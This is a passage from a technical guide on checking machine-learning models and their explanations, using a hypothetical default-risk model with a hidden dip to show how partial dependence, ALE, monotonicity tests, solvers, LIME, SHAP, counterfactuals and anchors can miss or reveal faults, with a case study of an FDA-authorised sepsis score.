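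An ALE curve reveals the dip only if low earners make up enough of the applicants near it. Between 0.55 and 0.60, predicted risk rises by 0.02 for better-paid applicants and falls by 0.10 for low earners. If one applicant in ten in that interval is a low earner, the average change is a rise of 0.008, the same as for partial dependence. If low earners make up 30 percent, the average is a fall of 0.016, and the check fails. Partial dependence would still show a rise, because it uses the share of low earners among all applicants.

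Friedman suggested comparing the average with the curves of a few randomly chosen cases, but with ten random applicants, there is a 35 percent chance that none is a low earner. It is safer to draw curves for every group that the model might treat differently, or to compute all the curves and sort them by their largest fall. Sorting also helps with large data sets, where thousands of overlapping lines are hard to read. Goldstein and colleagues also suggested starting all the curves from the same point, so that differences in shape stand out, and plotting each curve's slope.

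### How fine the grid must be

Suppose the provider uses debt ratios of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The low earner's predicted risks are then 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55, which form a straight line. The grid misses the dip for every applicant, so testing more applicants at the same ratios would not reveal it. Shifting the grid by 0.1 would reveal it, because the low earner's predicted risk falls from 0.29 at a ratio of 0.35 to 0.27 at a ratio of 0.60.

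A grid with steps of 0.1 always has a point inside this dip, but the assessor doesn't know in advance how wide a fault might be. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) searched for narrow dips and spikes in models made of many decision trees, and found them in almost every published model they examined. They also trained such a model to predict whether a breast lump is malignant. For one combination of the other inputs, a slight increase in a measure of cell deformity made the predicted likelihood of cancer drop sharply and then jump back up. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

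Analysts often space grid points so that each interval contains the same number of cases, as Apley did. This spacing is sensible for averages but leaves wide gaps where data are sparse. The dip in the default-risk model arose because few low earners had that much debt. A check for faults therefore also needs evenly spaced points.

For tree ensembles, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees, the provider can produce an ICE curve with no gaps. These models compare inputs with fixed thresholds, for example "debt ratio below 0.6". *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) explains that the thresholds divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and that the output is constant within each. The curve therefore needs only one grid point between each pair of neighbouring thresholds, plus one below the lowest and one above the highest. Aviation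 has a comparable rule for ordinary software. Tambon and colleagues describe a coverage criterion in the DO-178C standard that aims to test all the conditions contributing to a decision.

However, the curve is complete for only one applicant. A model with 20 inputs and ten thresholds for each has 11<sup>20</sup> regions, more than 600 billion billion, which is too many to run the model in each one.

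### Plots of two inputs

When an effect depends on another input, the analyst can vary both. Friedman defined partial dependence for pairs of inputs as well as single ones. A plot for debt ratio and income would show the dip in the default-risk model. ALE also has a two-input version, which isolates the interaction by taking a difference of differences. When the debt ratio rises from 0.55 to 0.60, the risk changes by +0.02 at an income of 22,000 euros and by −0.10 at 18,000. These changes would be equal if debt had the same effect at both incomes, but they differ by 0.12, the size of the mistaken subtraction.

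Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, and each pair needs its own plot. On a grid of 50 values per input, each partial dependence plot takes 2,500 model runs per applicant, while an ALE plot takes only four. Even if an assessor plots every pair, a fault can depend on a third input. If the dip affected only self-employed low earners, and one low earner in ten were self-employed, a two-input average would shrink it from 0.12 to 0.012. Unless the grid was very fine, predicted risk for low earners would then appear to rise with debt from one grid point to the next. Two-input plots are therefore useful where experts suspect an interaction, but an assessor can't rely on them to find an unexpected one.

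### At and beyond the edge of the data

A response curve looks the same where thousands of cases support it as where none do. Goldstein and colleagues recommend marking each curve at the applicant's real value, so that stretches without data stand out. They applied this to a neural network that predicted how much tasters would like a white wine. For many wines low in alcohol, the predicted score fell and then rose as pH increased, but no real wine lay on the rising part of those curves. The network had probably carried over a pattern from stronger wines.

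A written expectation is most useful where there is little or no outcome data to test accuracy. Of the 7,291 sites in the earthquake data, only four combined weak shaking with a long distance from an open edge, and the ground had not slid at any of them. Kumar found a combination of this kind where a model predicted a 54 percent probability of sliding. Four sites could hardly affect an accuracy score, but the prediction clearly violated the written expectation.

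Outside the range of the data, a model's behaviour depends on its type. The output of a tree ensemble stays constant past the outermost threshold. Other models continue their trend, sometimes to impossible values. At a debt ratio of 2.5, the default-risk model gives a well-paid applicant a default probability of 1.05. Someone with a large mortgage could easily have such a ratio, so the lender has to enforce the input range it wrote down at the start, for instance by sending applicants outside it to a loan officer.

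### Testing for monotonicity

A model is monotone in an input if the output never moves in the wrong direction when that input rises. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) distinguishes a weak form, in which all other inputs stay the same, from a strong form, in which they may change freely. Credit experts normally mean the weak form. In the default-risk model, an applicant with an income of 25,000 euros and a debt ratio of 0.60 has a lower predicted risk (0.29) than one with 18,000 euros and a ratio of 0.50 (0.35). This violates the strong form for debt ratio, but it is reasonable because the first applicant earns more.

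Each test compares two cases that differ only in the input under study. Comparing random pairs of applicants instead will give a misleading result. Alif and Afrin prove that a perfectly monotone model can fail nearly half of such comparisons if its other inputs matter enough. In their census experiment, networks that could not violate the rules failed on 29 percent of random pairs, the same rate as ordinary networks that violated them.

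Monotone training data do not guarantee a monotone model either. Sharma and Wehrheim describe a decision tree that classifies all five of its training customers correctly. In the training data, longer contracts never go with smaller loans, yet the tree reduces one new customer's loan from high to medium when the contract length rises from 9 to 10.

For neural networks, analysts can test the slope of the output at many points instead of comparing pairs. This test would fail on the default-risk model, whose output rises with debt at a slope of 0.40 everywhere except at ratios of 0.6 and 0.7, where it jumps. A random test point will almost never land on either ratio, so the test would find no violations. Models with jumps, including all tree ensembles, need tests that compare outputs at two input values a definite distance apart.

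With such pairs, the analyst can calculate how common violations could be even if the tests find none. If 2,000 random tests find no violation, the analyst can be 95 percent confident that violations make up less than 0.15 percent of the population sampled. Among 100,000 applicants, up to about 150 could still be affected. In the default-risk model, raising the debt ratio by 0.05 lowers the predicted risk for about one applicant in 200. A random sample of 200 applicants would have a 37 percent chance of including none of them, whereas a sample of 2,000 would almost certainly include some.

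The answer also depends on where the sample comes from. Alif and Afrin sampled both real cases and random combinations of inputs within the observed ranges. On census data, their ordinary networks broke at least one rule for about 5 percent of real cases but 26 percent of random combinations. The 5 percent figure is more relevant to today's customers, but if the lender expects new kinds of applicants, the 26 percent figure matters more, although many random combinations will never occur. A compromise is to cut off the most extreme 1 percent at each end of every input's range before generating the random combinations.

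Directed searches find violations faster than random ones. Sharma and Wehrheim train a decision tree to imitate the model, use a logic program to compute inputs where the tree violates monotonicity, and then try these on the real model. If the real model behaves correctly, they retrain the tree with the new results and search again. In tests on 90 models, this method could outperform random testing in both effectiveness and speed. But even if the tree is monotone, the real model may still have a fault that the tree did not copy.

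### Choosing an acceptance threshold

A rule that allows no violations is simple but often too strict. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that the threshold for accepting a model as explainable depends on the context and on what the assessor requires. Likewise, someone has to decide how large a fall in a response curve counts as a violation and how many cases may have one.

The size limit can change the result greatly. Alif and Afrin found that ordinary networks trained on criminal-justice data broke a rule on 87 percent of the input space when almost any wrong slope counted, but on 46 percent when only clearly wrong slopes did. On two sets of census data, the figure dropped from 26 percent to 4 percent on one and 10 percent on the other. A generous limit can also hide a serious fault. With grid steps of 0.01, even the average curve of the default-risk model falls from 0.296 to 0.288 at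 a ratio of 0.60. With a limit of 0.01, this drop would not count as a violation, although it results from a fall of more than 0.11 for every low earner.

Summary scores have the same weakness. *Talking Trees*, a 2025 paper on decision trees built by a language model, subtracts the number of ICE curves with a violation from the number without one and divides by the total, so scores range from −1 (worst) to 1 (perfect). The default-risk model would score 0.8 because nine in ten curves have no violation, even though the model fails for every low earner. A separate limit for each group would prevent this.

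An assessor can start with the decision that depends on the output. With the lender's limit of 0.30, the dip means that a low earner refused at a debt ratio of 0.55 would be approved at 0.60. A fall that reverses a decision is hard to excuse, however rarely it happens. One of Kumar's models failed a rule only because it gave a site a 50.3 percent probability of sliding when the limit was 50. An assessor could reasonably treat that failure differently if the tolerance was written down before the test.

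When a test finds violations, the training data can help the assessor judge them. Chandra and colleagues examined 258 test cases in which a small change to the inputs altered a model's classification. In 35, nearby training cases also had different labels, so a different classification was to be expected. In 137, all the nearby training cases had the same label, which suggests a fault. The other 86 had no nearby training data, so the assessor would have to rely on expert judgment.

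### Proving a property for every input

Sampling works well for finding faults in a model, because one confirmed violation is enough to reject a rule, but it can never establish that no violation exists. In Alif and Afrin's most heavily corrected networks, sampling showed with 95 percent confidence that violations made up at most 0.19 percent of the input space. A targeted search still found violations for 63 percent of the rules they checked.

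Formal verification can rule out violations because it analyzes the model's structure instead of running examples. Kumar translated each decision tree into a chain of if-then statements and gave them to a solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. For each rule, the solver either finds an input that breaks it or proves that none exists within the stated range. To check monotonicity, it compares two copies of the model whose inputs differ only in the strength of the shaking.

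A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of its trees, so if no tree's output falls as shaking increases, the total cannot fall either. Checking 100 trees one by one took 0.6 seconds, compared with 480 seconds for the whole model. If some tree's output does fall, the tree-by-tree check is inconclusive because other trees may offset the drop, and the solver then has to check the whole model.

| Model | Result | Time | Source |
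|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trees, trained to be monotone in shaking | Proof that the shaking rule holds | 0.6 or 480 seconds | Kumar |
| 100 trees, unconstrained | Violations of all four rules tested | Up to 1 second per rule | Kumar |
| Additive model with paired inputs, unconstrained | Violation of the distance rule | 1,331 seconds | Kumar |
| Up to 1,000 trees and hundreds of inputs | Search for narrow dips and spikes | Within about 1.5 hours in most cases | Chandra and colleagues |
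| Small neural networks, unconstrained | No proof for any rule | Stopped after 30 seconds per rule | Alif and Afrin |

Proofs are therefore practical for many of the tree models that lenders and insurers use, though how long they take is hard to predict. Chandra and colleagues prove that deciding whether a tree ensemble has a dip or spike of a given steepness is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, even if it is fast in most.

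Neural networks are harder to check. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), checking whether a trained network is monotone is as hard as certifying that it is robust, meaning that small input changes cannot alter its output too much. The same solvers can do both. The problem is harder still for networks built from smooth S-shaped functions, so existing tools either handle only networks made of straight-line pieces or sometimes fail to reach an answer. The networks in Alif and Afrin's tests had only two hidden layers of 32 to 64 units each, and longer runs or better tools might have proved some of the rules.

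The alternative is a model constrained so that it cannot violate the rule. The assessor then needs to check only that the provider applied the constraint correctly. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) compares its own design with eight others of this kind, including a constrained version of the tree method XGBoost. The loss of accuracy varies widely. Kumar's tree model was right for 69.3 percent of sites with the constraint and 82.5 percent without it, whereas Alif and Afrin found no measurable loss on any of their six data sets.

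Solvers can also bound how fast the output changes. A provider might claim that moving the debt ratio by 0.01 never changes the predicted risk by more than 0.01. The default-risk model violates this limit at a ratio of 0.60, where a low earner's predicted risk drops by almost 0.12. Similarly, Naik and colleagues check whether changing selected inputs to a tree ensemble across a limited number of thresholds can shift the output by more than a chosen amount. They also estimate how many regions of the input space are affected, with a guaranteed margin of error, for models of 10 to 100 trees. This gives an assessor some idea of how widespread a fault is, although a region may contain thousands of applicants or none.

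A bound on the rate of change can't replace a monotonicity check, because a steep curve may be reasonable. The default-risk model lowers predicted risk by 0.10 when income rises from 19,999 to 20,000 euros. The direction is right, but the drop would violate almost any bound on the effect of one extra euro. The provider would have to justify the step or replace it with a gradual decrease.

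## Explaining individual outputs

Besides response curves and proofs, providers submit local explanations of single cases. Four common methods are LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors. All four compare the case with other inputs, and the analyst's choice of comparison can decide whether the default-risk model passes a reasonableness check.

The example for all four methods is an applicant with an income of 18,000 euros, a debt ratio of 0.60 and a predicted risk of 0.27. This risk is below the lender's limit of 0.30, so the lender approves the loan. Without the mistaken subtraction, the predicted risk would be 0.39 and the lender would refuse.

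### LIME

LIME approximates the model near one case with a simple linear formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model that an analyst can run:

1. Create many altered versions of the case, for example by deleting words from a text or changing values in a table.
2. Run the model on each version.
3. Give each version z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original case x: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).
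4. Find the linear formula g, with a limited number of features, that makes the sum of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² as small as possible.

The explanation is a short list of features with positive or negative weights. A provider can use it to support the claim that the model relied on sensible inputs in this case and that each input pushed the model's output in the expected direction.

LIME can expose a model that relies on irrelevant inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. Its decision on one message rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. A reader will probably find a fault this common in the first few explanations.

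The dip in the default-risk model is rarer, and whether LIME shows it depends on σ, the width of the neighbourhood. Suppose the analyst varies only the debt ratio, in steps of 0.05, and weights all versions equally. The table gives the best-fitting line for three neighbourhoods.

| Debt ratios used | Fitted change in risk per extra 0.1 of debt | Share of the variation the line accounts for |
|---|---|---|
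| 0.55 to 0.65 | −0.08 | 57% |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | +0.016 | 4% |
| 0.30 to 0.90 | +0.039 | 74% |

The expected rise recorded for the range check was 0.02 to 0.06. The result for the narrowest neighbourhood is clearly outside that range, while the result for the widest is within it. But without the dip, a straight line would fit perfectly in all three neighbourhoods, so the values in the last column are a warning even where the slope looks right. An assessor should ask for an estimate of how faithful the formula is on the altered versions. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an analyst can make this estimate and present it with the explanation.

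### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among players. When they are used to explain a model's output, the players are the inputs, and the gain is the difference between that output and a baseline output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same form, a baseline plus one number per input. They called their own version, which uses Shapley values as those numbers, SHAP.

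Let d be the number of inputs and v(S) the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S have the applicant's values. The attribution of input j is

φ<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. This amounts to switching the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the output changes when input j is switched, and averaging that change over all possible orders.

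Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only attributions with all three of the following properties. First, the baseline and the attributions add up to the model's output. Second, an absent input gets an attribution of zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before when added to any combination of the other inputs, its attribution does not fall. None of these properties guarantees that an input's attribution has the same sign as the effect of slightly changing that input for a given applicant.

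Two inputs can be changed in only two orders, so the calculation fits in a small table. The reference applicant earns more than 20,000 euros and has a debt ratio of 0.3, which gives a risk of 0.17. Changing only the debt ratio to 0.6 raises the risk to 0.29, and changing only the income raises it to 0.27.

| Order of changes | Effect of debt | Effect of income |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then income | 0.29 − 0.17 = 0.12 | 0.27 − 0.29 = −0.02 |
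| Income, then debt | 0.27 − 0.27 = 0.00 | 0.27 − 0.17 = 0.10 |
| Average, which is the attribution | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The attributions add up to 0.10, the difference between the model's outputs for the two applicants. Both are positive, as a credit expert would expect for higher debt and lower income. The debt attribution is also large enough, since 0.06 for an extra 0.3 of debt is 0.02 per 0.1, the lowest value the written expectation allows. The check passes, although the applicant is inside the dip and the model is wrong about them.

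Averaging has hidden the model's mistake. At a debt ratio of 0.6, switching to a low income reduces the risk by 0.02, which no expert would accept. An assessor who saw the separate steps would notice this, but in a model with 20 inputs, each attribution averages over 524,288 sets of inputs, too many for anyone to read. The attributions would have been 0.12 and 0.10 without the mistake, but the assessor doesn't have those figures for comparison.

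### Background data

Providers usually compare an applicant with a sample of past cases, called the background data, rather than with a single reference applicant. In the most common version of SHAP, a feature's attribution is the average of its attributions against each of these cases, so the choice of background data can change whether it is positive or negative.

If the well-paid reference applicant had a debt ratio of 0.55 instead of 0.3, the attribution for debt would be −0.04, and the check would fail. It would also fail for any other well-paid reference with a debt ratio between 0.45 and 0.60, although the attribution is closer to zero towards the lower end. A low-income reference with a debt ratio of 0.5 would show the problem more clearly, because only debt differs and its attribution is −0.08. But if the background sample were mostly well-paid people with modest debts, such comparisons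 would have little effect on the average. An assessor who suspects a problem among low earners can ask the provider to repeat the calculation with low earners as the background.

Explaining fraud models is particularly difficult because developers often add synthetic fraud cases to the training data to make up for the shortage of real ones. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, used a public set of 590,540 transactions, of which 3.5 percent were fraudulent. They warn that adding synthetic cases before setting test data aside can distort the background data against which attributions are measured. Suppose a model's average output is 0.035 on real transactions and 0.50 on an artificially balanced set. For a transaction with a score of 0.30, the attributions would add up to +0.265 against the first background, making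 the transaction look suspicious, and −0.20 against the second, making it look reassuring.

### Interventional and conditional versions

Analysts must also choose how to fill in the inputs outside S. The interventional version takes them from the background cases, whether or not the resulting combination is realistic. If S contains a single input, v(S) is a point on that input's partial dependence curve, so this version has the same problem with impossible applicants. The conditional version averages only over people who share the applicant's values for the inputs in S. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP conditionally but also offer a shortcut that treats the inputs as independent, which gives the interventional version. Günther and colleagues describe the interventional version as widely used.

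Interventional and conditional attributions can disagree about whether an input matters at all. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to the risk of low earners and ignores postcode, and that the low earners, one applicant in ten, all live in a postcode where nobody else lives. For a low earner, the interventional attributions are 0.09 for income and zero for postcode. The conditional ones are 0.045 each, because postcode identifies a low earner as reliably as income does. An assessor needs the interventional version to find out whether the model uses postcode, while the conditional version is useful for checking whether the model's outputs follow a characteristic that it does not use directly.

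### Computing SHAP values

The number of sets doubles with every added input, so most software estimates the attributions. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, uses the same kind of weighted linear fit as LIME but replaces LIME's distance weights with fixed ones. If s of the d inputs keep the applicant's values, the weight is (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of sets of size s. Sets that are nearly empty or nearly full get the most weight.

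*Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists a faster method for tree ensembles called TreeSHAP. It computes the attributions exactly by working through the branches of each tree, without running the model on every set. It needs access to the trees, so a bank may be unable to use it on a vendor's secret model. Exact computation removes only sampling error, which the calculation for the example applicant didn't have because it was also exact.

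TreeSHAP software can use either a background sample or the number of training cases that went down each branch, and the two can give different results. It may also explain the model's output in log-odds rather than probabilities, because log-odds is the scale on which many boosted-tree models add up their trees. A provider should therefore record the background, the version of the method and the scale along with the values, so that another analyst can reproduce them.

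### Counterfactuals

An analyst finds a counterfactual explanation by defining a distance between inputs and searching for the closest input that reverses the decision. Providers use the result as evidence that decisions change for sensible reasons, for example that a refused applicant would have succeeded with less debt.

Günther and colleagues distinguish strong counterfactuals, which are the closest inputs to the applicant's that have a different outcome, from weak ones, which merely have a different outcome. A strong counterfactual implies that the decision is the same at every closer input, while a weak one establishes the outcome at just one other point. In practice, search programs often use shortcuts and can't guarantee that they have found the closest counterfactual.

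For the example applicant, a counterfactual reveals the fault that the SHAP values did not show. The closest refusal is just below a debt ratio of 0.60, because at 0.599 the predicted risk would be about 0.39. Any credit expert would be alarmed to read that "the bank would have refused this loan if the applicant had owed slightly less." For a low earner with a debt ratio of 0.65, however, the closest refusal is just above 0.675, a ratio still inside the dip, where the predicted risk passes 0.30. That applicant's counterfactual is that slightly more debt would have led to a refusal, which sounds normal.

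The provider's search rules matter even more. Lenders mostly produce counterfactuals for people they refuse, so they probably wouldn't produce one for the example applicant, who got the loan. Lenders also tend to restrict the search to changes they would recommend to a customer, which rules out any increase in debt. For an assessment, the provider should include approved applicants and search without that restriction.

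The choice of distance measure also needs a justification. Suppose a refused applicant with an income of 18,000 euros and a debt ratio of 0.55 would be approved with either 2,000 euros more income or a debt ratio 0.05 lower. Which change is smaller depends on how the analyst converts euros into debt ratio.

### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that the case satisfies and that nearly always leads to the same decision. The search usually starts with a rule that everyone satisfies and adds conditions until the rule is reliable enough. Günther and colleagues define the two numbers that describe its quality:

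- coverage is the probability that a randomly chosen case satisfies the rule;
- precision is the probability that a case satisfying the rule gets the same decision as the explained case.

Anchors are attractive as evidence because each one has a stated range of cases to which it applies. The provider can therefore claim that the model behaves consistently for a known share of applicants, which a list of attributions cannot support.

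Suppose debt ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every income, and the provider requires at least 95 percent precision. The rule "debt ratio at most 0.62" then explains the example applicant's approval. It covers 62 percent of applicants, and the lender approves 96 percent of those. This applicant's approval is a mistake, but the rule groups it with many correct ones, and an expert would find it reasonable that people with moderate debts get loans.

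Requiring 100 percent precision changes the rule with the highest coverage to "debt ratio from 0.60 to 0.625", which covers only 2.5 percent of applicants. The lower limit is suspicious because less debt should not put an approval at risk. Assessors can therefore learn from asking why a rule stops where it does and from examining cases that satisfy a rule but get the opposite decision.

### Heat maps for image models

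Images have no named features such as income or debt, so LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out different combinations of them and fits a weight to each patch. Other methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The result is a heat map laid over the image, which providers use to support the claim that the model relied on the relevant part, such as the lung rather than a label in the corner of the X-ray.

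A heat map shows where the evidence is in an image but not how the model used it. For example, if a skin-lesion model has learned to treat a dark, irregular edge as harmless, its heat map may still highlight the lesion. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that some rules can't be expressed as patches of an image. If a model classifies every sepia-toned photograph as retro, no particular patch is responsible.

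### Choosing which cases to explain

To draw a conclusion about the whole model, a provider has to explain more than one case, and selecting cases at random is the easiest method to defend. If a fault affects a share p of applicants, the probability that n random cases include none of them is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For a fault that affects 0.5 percent of applicants, that probability is 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.61, with 100 cases, and it takes about 600 cases to bring it below 0.05. The main obstacle is the time an expert needs to read 600 explanations carefully, which is much longer than the time needed to compute them. Ribeiro and colleagues explained one output of a model with 1,000 trees in less than three seconds on a laptop, so 600 would take less than half an hour.

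Sampling by group, or stratum, helps if the assessor has some idea where to look. If a fault affects 0.5 percent of all applicants but occurs only in the tenth with the lowest incomes, it affects 5 percent of that group. A sample of 59 from the group is then enough. If the fault could be in any of ten equally large groups, the assessor needs 59 from each, or 590 in total, which is almost the same number as without grouping.

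Assessors can also focus on cases near the decision threshold, where a small error changes the outcome, or on cases where the model turned out to be wrong. The next table compares these choices for the default-risk model. It again assumes evenly spread debt ratios, which puts 1 percent of applicants inside the dip, and also assumes the model is right everywhere else.

| Cases to choose from | Share inside the dip | Chance that 100 cases include none | Cases needed for a chance below 5% |
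|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1% | 37% | 299 |
| Approved borrowers who later defaulted | 2.8% | 6% | 107 |
| Predicted risk between 0.27 and 0.33 | 6.3% | 0.2% | 47 |
| Low earners | 10% | Under 0.01% | 29 |

Choosing among errors improves the odds of finding the fault only moderately, because most defaults are bad luck that no model could have foreseen. It also misses people the lender wrongly refused. Choosing near the threshold works well here partly by coincidence, because the mistaken subtraction moves low earners to a risk of 0.27 to 0.31. It would miss a fault that lowered someone's risk from 0.20 to 0.10.

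Ribeiro and colleagues proposed an automatic alternative, SP-LIME, which selects a few explanations that together cover the most important features with little repetition. This saves the reader time and is good at exposing an irrelevant feature that the model uses often. But the default-risk model has only two features, and the explanation for a single ordinary low earner could cover both. SP-LIME could then leave out the dip, because adding someone from it would not increase coverage.

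These calculations assume that an expert who sees a faulty case will recognise it. If only half of the faulty cases have explanations that look wrong, the number of cases needed roughly doubles, from 600 to 1,200 for the fault that affects 0.5 percent. In the default-risk model, with the reference applicant used in the SHAP calculation, every low earner in the dip gets positive attributions for debt and income, and the debt attribution is always within the expected size. The model would therefore pass the check even if the provider explained every applicant.

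### Summarising attributions over a population

An analyst can compute attributions for thousands of cases and combine them instead of reading explanations one by one. The usual ranking by mean absolute attribution loses the signs and is barely affected by the dip. The mistaken subtraction lowers both attributions by 0.06 for applicants in the dip, but these are one applicant in 100, so each average changes by only 0.0006.

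A scatter plot of the same numbers is far more useful. When each applicant's attribution for debt is plotted against their debt ratio, most points lie on a rising line that reaches 0.12 at a ratio of 0.60. The low earners in the dip lie 0.06 below that line and, among 1,000 applicants, form a separate cluster of about ten points. An assessor should ask for a plot of the individual values behind any ranking, with the other inputs marked by colour.

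Medical studies often draw much stronger conclusions from these summaries. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* (2025) presents a model that predicts which patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will die in hospital. The ratio of two blood proteins, CRP and albumin, had the largest mean absolute SHAP value (0.32), followed by a standard bedside score (0.15). The paper treats the agreement between these results and established markers as support for the model's "biological plausibility and clinical validity". It also includes SHAP explanations for two patients.

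The ranking supports the relevance of these measurements, because doctors already associate them with severe sepsis. But a model that mistakenly treated a high CRP/albumin ratio as protective could produce the same ranking. The explanations for the two patients show whether a measurement raised or lowered the predicted risk, but only for those two patients. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* (2026) is more careful, stating that its SHAP values describe how the model behaves on the data analysed and do not show that a feature causes sepsis.

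### A sepsis score in US hospitals

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, developed by Prenosis, is a documented example from a regulatory submission. It uses up to 22 measurements to estimate whether a hospital patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. The US medical device regulator, the FDA (2024), authorised it in April 2024. Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, has republished the agency's summary of the evidence.

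The model is a random forest of 1,000 trees, trained on data from 2,366 patients. Next to each score, clinicians see which measurements raised or lowered it relative to the mean score in the training data, based on SHAP values. Calculating these values exactly would involve about 4.2 million subsets of the 22 inputs, so the software estimates them from 100 rounds of random sampling. A fixed seed ensures that the same patient always gets the same explanation, but it does not make the estimate more accurate.

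Prenosis submitted two analyses of these values, both using data from its clinical validation study. The first ranked the measurements by the sum of their absolute SHAP values. Procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, came first, followed by respiratory rate and platelets. White blood cell count came last.

The second analysis tested reproducibility. The company made 200 copies of each patient's record, added random measurement error to each and recalculated the SHAP values. It then computed an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when the added error changes the values little compared with the differences between patients. The target was above 0.90 for the ten highest-ranked measurements and above 0.75 for the rest, with none below 0.50. Only temperature missed its target, though it stayed above 0.50. The summary says the results support the conclusion that the values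 are "adequately reproducible and correct". The results are good evidence of reproducibility, but a method that consistently credited the wrong measurement could pass the same test.

A sample screen in the summary shows why the baseline matters. It lists a white blood cell count of 11.5 among the factors that decreased the patient's risk, although 11.5 is slightly above the usual normal range and a raised count is a common sign of infection. This could be a fault, or it could be correct if most of the training patients had higher counts, since the attribution compares this patient with them and not with a healthy person. The screen alone is not enough to tell which, but a response curve for white blood cell count would help.

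The FDA's order for devices of this type requires clinical performance testing, tests of how outputs respond to altered inputs, and "monotonicity of any device outputs presented as risk scores". It does not require SHAP values. Monotonicity means something different here than in the credit example. Prenosis divided the scores into eight bands and showed that the observed rate of sepsis rose from 1 percent in the lowest to 70 percent in the highest. That tests whether higher scores go with more sepsis, but not whether the score always rises when, say, a patient's breathing gets faster.

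The SHAP values had the narrower purpose of helping clinicians see how the software had arrived at a score. The summary warns that they do not indicate a measurement's clinical significance. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, tested this use with 30 clinicians, who interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments. All 30 preferred the screen with SHAP values to the one without. The study did not test whether the explanations helped clinicians notice a wrong score.

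## Testing whether the explanations can be trusted

An explanation is a measurement of a model, so an assessor needs to know how good the measuring method is. The available tests mostly check whether explanations are faithful to the model or stable under small changes. A method can be stable without being faithful, like a thermometer that reads 20 degrees whatever the temperature.

### Measuring fidelity

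LIME's explanation is itself a formula, so an analyst can compare its results with the model's. Let f be the model, g the formula and z<sub>1</sub> to z<sub>n</sub> the altered versions of the case. If all versions count equally, the surrogate error is

error = √( [ (f(z<sub>1</sub>) − g(z<sub>1</sub>))² + … + (f(z<sub>n</sub>) − g(z<sub>n</sub>))² ] / n )

The model predicts a risk of 0.27 for the low earner with a debt ratio of 0.60 because of the mistaken subtraction. If the analyst fits LIME's line to debt ratios from 0.30 to 0.90, its average error is 0.043, but at 0.60 the line gives a risk of 0.37, which is 0.10 above the model's prediction. The average therefore understates the error for the applicant whose prediction the line is meant to explain, so a provider should report both errors.

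Attributions need a different test. In a deletion test, the analyst replaces the case's inputs with baseline values, starting with the input that has the largest attribution, and records the output after each step. If x<sub>−k</sub> is the case with its top k inputs replaced, the change after k steps is

change(k) = |f(x) − f(x<sub>−k</sub>)|

If the ranking is faithful, the output should change a lot in the first few steps. An insertion test starts from the baseline case and puts the real values back in the same order. Analysts usually average the results over all steps.

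Deletion and insertion can give opposite results. Against a well-paid reference applicant with a debt ratio of 0.3, the low earner's SHAP values were 0.06 for debt and 0.04 for income. Deletion, which replaces the low earner's debt ratio with 0.3, leaves the risk at 0.27, as if debt had no effect. Insertion, which gives the reference applicant a debt ratio of 0.60, raises the risk from 0.17 to 0.29, more than the difference between the two applicants. Without the dip, both tests would give a change of 0.12. The assessor can tell from the conflict that debt and income interact, and can then use response curves to see how.

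Like partial dependence, deletion can produce unrealistic inputs on which the model may behave strangely. Researchers have proposed removing the top-ranked inputs, retraining the model and measuring how much accuracy it loses. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) objects that people often use explanations because they have no access to the underlying model. Retraining also produces a different model from the one under assessment. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly et al., 2020) notes that tests based on altering inputs rank explanation methods inconsistently.

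### Why there is usually no correct answer to compare with

Most explanations can't be checked against a known correct value, the way engineers calibrate a gauge against a known pressure. When a model adds up one term per input, most people would accept each term as that input's contribution. But in the default-risk model, debt and income interact. The debt ratio raised the low earner's risk by 0, 0.06 or 0.12, depending on exactly which question is asked, and more computing power would not settle which question to ask. Oh (2024) notes in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that researchers still debate whether a true explanation exists.

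Narrower questions do have correct answers. For a model with few inputs, an analyst can check an estimated SHAP value against the exact Shapley value for the same background data. This tests the calculation, but not whether a Shapley value is the right measure of importance. Oh still defends post-hoc methods for scientific research if scientists treat the results as approximations and test them rigorously. An assessor can ask for the same, but most available tests are indirect.

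### Stability under small changes to the input

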